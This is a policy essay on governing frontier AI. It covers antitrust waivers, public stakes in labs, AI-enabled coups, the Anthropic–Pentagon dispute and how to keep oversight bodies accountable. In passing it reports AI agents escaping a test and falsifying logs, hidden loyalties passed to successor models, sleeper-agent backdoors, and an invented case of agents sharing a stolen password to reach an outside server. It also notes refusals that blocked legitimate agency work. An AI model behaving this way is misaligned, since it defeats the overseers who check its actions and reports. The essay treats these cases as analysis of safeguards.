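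AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes it as broad, though PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei asked for a narrow one, limited to coordinating on safety. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller firms fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. That is hard to prove, but whatever their motives, companies that agreed to delay their next models would save money and face less pressure to cut prices.

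American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to meeting laboratories. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical details of cyberattacks, as long as they didn't share information such as prices or business plans. Laboratories could probably exchange warnings about escaping agents on that basis, but the statement doesn't settle whether they can agree on when to release a model.

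Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan, but a favourable reply would not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing. The companies would be safer if a public authority with the legal power ordered the slowdown, because they would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves. They may lobby together for such a law. A public order would also let officials set the slowdown's length and terms, so that the companies couldn't use it to divide up customers.

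### Public shares, with and without votes

Several proposals from 2026 would give more people shares in AI companies, rather than giving them AI systems. A share can carry income, votes or both, but only votes give its holder a say in what the company does.

| Proposal | Size | Who holds the shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's government stake | 5 per cent of OpenAI and perhaps of other laboratories | A public fund | Not specified in reports of the talks |
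| Elon Musk's share gifts | Two SpaceX shares per eligible child | Children's savings accounts | One per share |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of Anthropic, possibly rising | A company that Anthropic owns | None on general matters |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | 50 per cent of the largest AI companies | A public fund run by a commission | Yes, for use in blocking and promoting decisions |

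Altman's model is Alaska's fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes early talks about the plan, which might need an act of Congress. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Owning a share may give the government little control, judging by its 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel, where officials agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The OpenAI stake could still affect how the government regulates the company, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose more than $4 billion, and voters who expected a dividend might blame the regulator.

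The SpaceX shares promised to American children would carry far too few votes to check Elon Musk's control of the company. SpaceX plans to issue one new share for each active government-sponsored children's account, and Musk has promised to match it. With about 70 million accounts, the two gifts would be worth nearly $18 billion, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026). The share price had already fallen by about 13 per cent between his first promise in October and the larger one in November, according to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026). All 140 million shares together would carry about 0.2 per cent of the votes, while Musk would keep around 82 per cent. Families also generally couldn't sell their shares for up to five years, even if they disagreed with how he ran the company.

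Anthropic's fund gives the public no votes and no right to income. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) explains that Anthropic's board decides how the fund spends its money until the board approves a governance structure. The board may also add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half. The money could go to nonprofits, direct payments or help for workers, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The fund's shares were worth about $75 billion in late November, so it could do a great deal of good. But charities and universities that hoped for grants might become less willing to criticise the company. An independent board for the fund, with members whom Anthropic couldn't appoint or dismiss, would reduce that risk.

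Sanders's bill would concentrate power because it would give the public real control over the largest AI companies. These companies would pay a one-time tax in stock equal to half their equity. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and "push for policies that help" Americans, according to a summary quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A majority of four commissioners could therefore try to direct every leading laboratory at once, rather than only block their decisions. The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

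Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, is more cautious. It holds at most 10 per cent of any listed company and usually publishes its votes five days before a shareholder meeting. A public AI fund run this way could question executives openly and put safety proposals to a vote without running the companies. It would still need the founders' agreement to pass anything at companies where they hold most of the votes.

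## Limits on what leaders can order AI systems to do

Leaders face outside pressure from shareholders and regulators, and their own staff can also refuse orders. When Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, seized Berlin with rebel troops in March 1920, civil servants refused to work for him, central bank officials refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after about four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them held back, and legislators voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited the soldiers' reluctance for that outcome.

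One person's refusal to carry out an order is seldom enough to stop it. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so the government imprisoned him and sent in the army under other commanders. Refusal protects people mainly when a leader needs many helpers and can't replace them all, and AI could reduce the number needed.

Suppose an illegal order takes 100 people to carry out, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 13 per cent (0.98 to the hundredth power). If obedient AI systems do the work of 90 of those people, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, so the leader can probably avoid exposure without replacing everybody. Refusals also spread in practice, because people find courage when colleagues refuse, so replacing most of the staff may protect the leader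 even more than this calculation suggests.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed analysis of this danger. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try. Their analysis is about systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and are far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

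Their first risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The purchase looks legal, and the omission matters only when the head of state gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

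AI systems can also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most engineers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and no human employee would need to know. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which might end up in the armed forces.

The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might keep exclusive access to the most capable systems, citing security or productivity, and use them to design weapons or hack military robots already in service. Forethought points out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, since investigators would have weaker tools than the people hiding them.

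### Objections about likelihood

Coups have been very rare in rich, long-established democracies, and the argument depends on forecasts that many experts reject. Forethought acknowledges wide disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, but only if such systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Even if that estimate is right, an army might not trust these systems with weapons.

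Physical work is another obstacle. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, a figure that might fall below $1 with mass production, but it also says robots need much more technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, the machines will need people to repair, fuel and arm them, and those people can refuse to do so.

A plotter would also need AI that reliably does what it is told. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and falsified their own logs, so relying on similar agents to carry out a coup would be risky. Forethought replies, however, that an AI system with hidden aims of its own might help with the coup and then take power from the plotter.

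Other people will also have AI, and opponents with comparable systems could expose a plot to seize power or defend against it, unless one company or government had pulled far ahead. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with one leading project, but still serious with several.

These objections make a sudden takeover by robot soldiers seem unlikely. They apply less to a gradual takeover, in which an elected leader uses obedient AI to watch opponents, censor critics and do the work of officials who resigned in protest. These tasks are office work that doesn't require robots, and AI systems already do some of it.

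### Safeguards and who could remove them

AI companies already publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Forethought wants these rules to forbid helping with a coup and to make AI research systems refuse to insert hidden loyalties. This would stop an official or middle manager who simply asked a model for help. A company's leaders could still train a version without the rules, or sell one to a government, so publishing the rules helps most if the company must also disclose exceptions. Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

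Requiring several people to approve the most dangerous uses of AI would stop one executive from acting in secret. The American armed forces have a similar rule for nuclear weapons, which no one may handle alone. But the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, so the rule restrains only subordinates. An AI company could require three of five named people to approve any change to a model's rules on obedience. This would do little to restrain a chief executive who could dismiss all five, so at least some of them should work for someone else. Armed forces could not wait for a vote while a missile was approaching, so they would need to approve defensive uses in advance. For armies, Forethought suggests limiting command so that no single person could direct enough AI systems to stage a coup.

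A record that users can't alter makes an order harder to deny later, though it doesn't block the order. Even if a separate system keeps the record, that system's administrator could delete it, and a government could classify it. A second institution, such as a court or an inspector general, should therefore hold a copy from the moment the record is made.

Outside testers could search a model for hidden loyalties, though evidence suggests this is difficult. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until they saw a particular signal, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a concealed objective. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but a fourth with only ordinary customer access did not. The teams knew there was a problem to find,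 which real auditors would not. A company can end such tests by withdrawing access, and so could a government that took over the model and classified it.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage that one compromised model can do. If an army buys a third of its AI from each of three independent companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI affects only a third of the army's systems. The army can end this protection by giving all the work to a single supplier. Having several suppliers also lets a leader take an objectionable job to whichever one objects least. A law setting out a minimum list of jobs that every supplier must refuse would prevent this.

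Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, partly because leaders may only think of seizing power when an easy opportunity appears. Removing safeguards may also alert others, as when a chief executive suddenly dismisses three approvers and cancels an audit, giving the board a reason to ask why.

### Law-following AI

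In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose as a general rule that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. If a minister told it to forge election results, it would refuse, as an honest official should. They would start with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Older proposals involved translating laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal text. Lawmakers would impose duties directly on the agents and would not need to give them rights.

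Limits set by law have an advantage over rules a company writes for itself, because legislators, unlike the company, answer to voters. An AI agent might also be more dependable than a human official, since no one can pressure it by threatening its family or pension.

The hard cases are orders whose legality is disputed. An AI agent told in 2010 to collect Americans' phone records for the National Security Agency would have found that a secret court had approved the order. Refusing would have meant putting its own reading of the law, or its developer's, above the court's, but complying would have meant taking part in a programme that other judges later ruled unlawful.

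A reasonable compromise is to follow military law, which expects soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders but not every order that a lawyer might question. When an order is doubtful, the agent could require a named official to take responsibility for it in writing, and send a copy to someone outside the chain of command. If the action would be irreversible and the delay tolerable, the agent could wait for a court to rule. These steps would not have stopped the phone programme, but more people would have known about it early enough to object.

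Training AI agents to refuse illegal orders is a much weaker check on leaders who have already captured the legislature and the courts than on leaders who break the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. The Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers intimidated the rest. An AI agent that checked only whether parliament had voted would have obeyed every decree that followed. Developers could train agents to keep following the old constitution until independent courts confirmed a change, but those agents might also obstruct a legitimate reform, and the developers would have gained a say over which constitutional changes count.

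Requiring AI agents only to follow the law also permits harmful acts that no law forbids. For example, American agencies can buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a law-following agent would probably help combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about uses of this kind.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, from contract to court

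American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The defence department nevertheless gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

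In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use before the model was added to a new military platform. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance lawmakers had never considered.

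An overseas operation added to the mistrust. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The evidence before Lin was weaker. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to another supplier, and Amodei had since told the department that the company did not object.

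Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude is a danger to the armed forces, while compelling Anthropic to provide it would imply that it is indispensable to them.

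Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

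Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

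| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free-speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result for the government | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain lawful |

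Lin noted that the government's whole rationale came from one four-page memo, and that the government had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could also punish Anthropic.

The Washington majority agreed that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions". But the 2018 law covers products that someone may manipulate to affect how they work, and Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use Claude's design to withhold functions the department believed it was entitled to. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that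 the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Katsas's reading is troubling because it could let a secretary of war treat any safeguard that works by refusal as a supply-chain risk. That includes a published rule against helping with a coup, because such a rule also changes how a model functions. The court required evidence of a threat to national security, which should exclude frivolous cases, but judges rarely second-guess officials on that question.

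Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by early December.

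For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to have moved all classified work off Claude by October. What Anthropic forbids is still disputed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. That conflicts with Lin's finding that only two restrictions were in dispute, and with RedState's report that Anthropic has allowed weapons development.

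### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The government's best argument is that voters elected the president, not Amodei. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A supplier doesn't know the classified facts behind an operation, and a commander can't plan around a dozen companies' separate lists of forbidden uses. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If they did propose that, officials had good reason to object.

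The department also denied wanting either contested use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. But a government may reasonably refuse to accept that it needs a contractor's permission, even for things it has no plans to do.

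Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army, because a supplier can't choose targets or stop the military from buying elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal therefore stopped very little, but it made the department argue its case in public and in court.

Losing a contract worth up to $200 million is an ordinary cost of disagreeing with a customer, but Anthropic estimated that the wider ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Few companies would refuse a demand if refusing cost them that much. In October, 17 former senior security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, backed Anthropic's petition. They warned that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former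 National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The two positions are largely compatible. The department should be free to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the supplier should be free to withdraw without losing its other customers. Congress, rather than either of them, should ultimately decide the rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Since 2012, department policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own policy. A statute would be harder to change and would apply regardless of which company supplied the model.

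### If the state takes over AI development

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government could take control of AI without buying a company, by ordering a laboratory to supply a model on the government's terms. It could go further and run the laboratory under contract or own it outright.

Nationalisation would replace unelected executives with an elected government, which would have no shareholders demanding an early release. The government could guard the models better against theft, and American companies would no longer be racing each other. But most of the outside checks on a private laboratory would disappear. There would be no rival American company to expose mistakes, no supplier to refuse an order and no share price to fall. The regulator and the laboratory would answer to the same president, and victims would find it harder to sue because American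 law shields many government decisions from claims for damages.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, suggests how few checks might remain in a secret programme. Congress paid for it, though only a few members knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, asked about one of its plants but agreed to stop asking when the secretary of war told him it was secret. He learned the full story only after becoming president in April 1945. That July, 70 scientists on the project signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb, but it probably never reached him.

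A president might not be able to seize an AI laboratory without Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. If a takeover of AI needed a statute, legislators would have the most leverage before they passed it. They could require outside testers with security clearance, approval by several people for the most dangerous uses, and a ban on using the systems for partisan purposes. Afterwards they would still control the budget, but their intelligence committees would depend heavily on what the agencies chose to show them.

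Employees would be one of the last checks on leaders, since they could still resign or refuse orders unless AI had replaced them. Forethought advises against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A state could instead divide the work. In 1952 the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, to compete with the original at Los Alamos, and scientists at each came to review the other's designs. These reviews helped catch technical errors, but both laboratories took orders from the same government, so neither could do much about a bad order from it.

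## How to keep an oversight body accountable

An office that can halt work at an AI company can do harm by misusing that power or by never using it. How easily others can correct the office depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who pays them and how long its orders last. Each choice involves a trade-off, because a rule that protects overseers from companies and politicians usually protects them from voters too.

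### Who appoints the members, and for how long

If one person appoints every member, voters know whom to blame for a bad choice, but that person can fill the body with allies. American law divides the decision for the Federal Trade Commission: the president nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*).

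In Italy, the president, parliament and the country's senior judges each choose five of the 15 members of the Constitutional Court, so capturing one of the three doesn't produce a majority. Dividing the choice this way can also delay appointments. Parliament's parties could not agree on replacements, and by early 2025 the court was down to 11 judges, the fewest with which it can sit. An AI oversight body with that many empty seats might be unable to stop anything. A law could avoid this by letting a senior judge fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days.

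Long terms make it easier for members to offend the politicians who chose them. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One seat normally comes free every two years, so a president needs two full terms to appoint a majority unless governors leave early. Fourteen years is too long for AI, because someone appointed in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT appeared, would still be in office today. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three-year terms for a body that would judge companies' public answers about who controls their AI.

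Members who want another term may try to please whoever decides on it, which is a reason to allow only one. J. Edgar Hoover, who had no term limit, ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, collecting damaging information about politicians, until he died in 1972. Congress then limited directors to a single ten-year term. But a fixed term doesn't protect an official whom the president can fire. President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term as FBI director.

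### Two Supreme Court cases on dismissal

For most of the twentieth century, Congress protected the heads of many regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has now removed most of that protection.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010) concerned a board that Congress created in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects audit firms and can fine them up to $15 million or ban them from auditing those companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members to staggered five-year terms, and could originally dismiss them only for serious failings, after a hearing. Everyone in the case accepted that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for good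 cause.

Board members therefore had two layers of protection. If the president thought one of them was neglecting the job and the SEC disagreed, the president could do almost nothing. Five of the nine justices held that this was unconstitutional, partly because the public couldn't tell whom to blame for the board's mistakes. They let the board continue but allowed the SEC to dismiss its members at will. The SEC removed the board's chair in June 2021, a few months after a new president took office, and the next chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The ruling had made the board easier for elected politicians to control, and its leadership now changed with the administration.

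The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed the remaining layer of protection against dismissal for FTC commissioners. In March 2025, Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. On 29 June 2026, six justices ruled that he was entitled to do this. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses the president's power when it writes binding rules, punishes companies and sues them, and that voters can hold a president responsible for that work only if the president can dismiss the people who do it. He added that an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

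Three justices dissented. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises their objections, including that independent agencies date back to 1887 and that the Constitution does not specifically address dismissal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter had earlier told NPR it was vital for the court to preserve the commission's independence.

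On the same day, the court voted five to four to keep Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause. Trump had tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The court ruled that he first had to give her proper notice and a chance to respond. It relied on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

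Congress could still create an AI regulator with power to write rules and punish companies, but the president could probably fire its leaders at any time. If that regulator oversaw a standards board like the one Demis Hassabis proposes, it could probably dismiss the board's members. A president who wanted a friendly company's model released could then have anyone who objected replaced. The FTC is already investigating AI laboratories, and the president can now fire a commissioner for voting to sue one.

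Roberts is right that letting the president fire regulators gives voters someone to blame, but a president in a second term can't stand for re-election. On the other hand, protecting regulators from being fired can let a bad one stay for years after voters have rejected the policy.

The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to limit a president's influence without protecting officials from dismissal. It could take powers back from an agency, require a minimum number of members for any decision, or require more than a bare majority. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act, and the president has three allies on it. The allies need at least one opponent's vote. If the president fires both opponents, the commission can't act until the Senate confirms another member.

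Whether that paralysis is safe depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If companies need its approval before they release a model, they can't release any new models while it is paralyzed. But if they can release a model unless the commission stops them, a paralyzed commission can't block any release, and a president who opposes regulation could prevent it by firing two people.

A duty to explain dismissals is easier to pass but weaker. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a government department. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them because he could give notice and fire them again.

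*Slaughter* interprets the federal constitution, so it doesn't stop California or Illinois from protecting the head of a state AI regulator from being fired without cause. That is another reason for Congress not to abolish the states' role.

### Who pays

A legislature that sets an overseer's budget every year can cut it to punish overreach, but can also cut it on behalf of a generous donor. Compulsory fees avoid this problem. Every firm that audits a listed company in the United States must pay the accounting board an annual fee, and a firm can't stop paying because an inspection went badly.

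Congress tried a different protection for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit, so legislators don't vote on its budget each year. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to ask for the next instalment. This funding arrangement gives an agency little protection from a director who wants to shrink it.

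Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company could not take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the trust would eventually have run out without the second payment. If AI overseers get the irrevocable funding that Yoshino and Lemos want, a founding law or contract should specify who will add to it, how much and when. Otherwise, the overseer will have to ask the company it oversees for more.

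Rosenbacke and colleagues would let no contributor provide more than 20 per cent of their proposed body's money, and would secure two years of funding before it published its first judgement. The limit requires at least five contributors. If the five leading laboratories were the only ones and one withdrew, the other four would each have to provide 25 per cent, which would break the limit just when the body was under pressure. The proposal avoids this by also charging large investors.

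### Scope and sunset clauses

A broad mandate lets an overseer extend an investigation to new subjects. From 1978, American law let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials, with no fixed budget or deadline. In 1994, Kenneth Starr took over an inquiry into President Bill Clinton's property dealings. By 1998, he was investigating whether Clinton had lied about an affair. The attorney general and the judges had approved the extension, so requiring permission did little to keep the inquiry narrow.

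The independent counsel law had a sunset clause, meaning it would lapse on a set date unless legislators renewed it. By 1999 both parties had seen independent counsels investigate presidents from their own party, and Congress let the law expire. Repealing a permanent law would have required a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

A useful power can expire in the same way. Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security used to check whether American chemical plants were secure against terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew their authority, but a single senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the authority lapsed. An AI company with one determined ally in the Senate could try to block a renewal the same way. One remedy is to extend an expiring power automatically for six months, during which both chambers must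 hold a recorded vote on it.

The law must also specify which companies an overseer covers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators decide which large nonbank financial companies needed stricter supervision. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the selection rules became tighter in 2023 and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change. A threshold fixed by law, such as a set amount of computing power, is harder for officials to manipulate but soon goes out of date. Mehta would review his proposed reporting rules at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. Legislators could allow a threshold to be updated in a similar way but keep the right to reject changes.

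### Reasons, appeals and jobs in industry

In Sweden, a council of senior judges publishes its opinion of important bills before parliament votes. It can't block a bill, but the public can see when a government ignores its advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues model their proposed oversight body on this council. It would show each judgement to the company first and print the company's reply, unchanged, beside it. Publishing the reasons for stopping an AI model is harder, because they may describe a flaw that criminals could use. As with incident reports, the overseer could publish a summary at once and the details later.

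A company also needs a way to overturn an overseer's mistake before the damage is permanent. In October 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two French makers of electrical equipment, Schneider and Legrand. Schneider used a fast-track appeal and won, but the ruling took a year. By then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand, and it went through with the sale. It later claimed more than €1.6 billion in damages and received €50,000. Frontier laboratories release models every few months, so they would need a ruling within days. If appeals are easy, companies will use them against almost every order, so the overseer will need enough lawyers to keep up.

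Jobs in industry can compromise even an overseer with secure funding. In 2015 an inspector left the accounting board to join KPMG, one of the firms it oversees, and took a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Other leaks followed, including some from a board employee who wanted a job at KPMG. The firm used the lists to revise its audit work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training tests.

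Rosenbacke and colleagues want a waiting period before supervisors can join a laboratory they have overseen. Senior American bank examiners must already wait a year. A longer wait would be safer, but it would deter the people an AI overseer needs most, since laboratories pay very well and may be the only other employers for their skills. Paying former supervisors during the waiting period would help. In the other direction, Mehta would let laboratory staff join expert groups for limited periods but exclude them from cases involving a conflict of interest.

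### A stop order from start to finish

Rosenbacke and colleagues list the rules that a supervisor with a stop power would need, but leave most of the details open. The following invented case fills them in. A supervisor's team works inside a laboratory that is testing AI agents' hacking skills in a sealed environment. On Monday morning, the team sees agents passing each other a password for another company's server.

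1. **Evidence.** The published rules allow an emergency halt if there are specific signs that agents have reached, or are about to reach, an outside system. The team confirms from logs the agents can't alter that the password is real. The supervisor writes down the evidence, the laboratory's objections and what would prove the worry mistaken.
2. **Emergency halt.** On Monday evening the supervisor signs an order stopping these tests for five days. Customers can still use the laboratory's existing models. The supervisor can't tell the laboratory what to test instead.
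3. **Extension.** Only a separate panel can prolong the halt. On Friday it hears both sides, with advice from an engineer whom neither employs. It votes four to one for another 20 days. If it had not voted by Saturday evening, the tests could have resumed.
4. **Appeal.** The laboratory appeals to a judge, who must rule within a week. The tests stay off in the meantime. The judge decides whether the evidence met the published standard and whether a narrower order would have been enough.
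5. **Publication.** The public learns of the halt on the first day, including who signed it and when it ends. The panel publishes its reasons and the dissenting member's view after the ruling, leaving out the password and the flaw that exposed it. If anyone overrides the supervisor, the panel publishes that person's name and reason.
6. **Expiry.** The order ends after 25 days, or sooner if the laboratory fixes the fault. The supervisor can't issue another emergency halt on the same evidence.

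A longer halt should require stronger evidence. Suppose each day without the tests costs the laboratory $10 million, and a break-in would do $1 billion of damage. The five-day halt costs $50 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of preventing a break-in. The 20-day extension costs $200 million, so the chance should be above 20 per cent. The panel can reasonably ask for stronger evidence at that point because the supervisor's team has had five days to investigate.

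The ban on repeated emergency orders matters because temporary powers tend to last when their holder can renew them. In November 1979, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran. It lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed it for more than 45 years.

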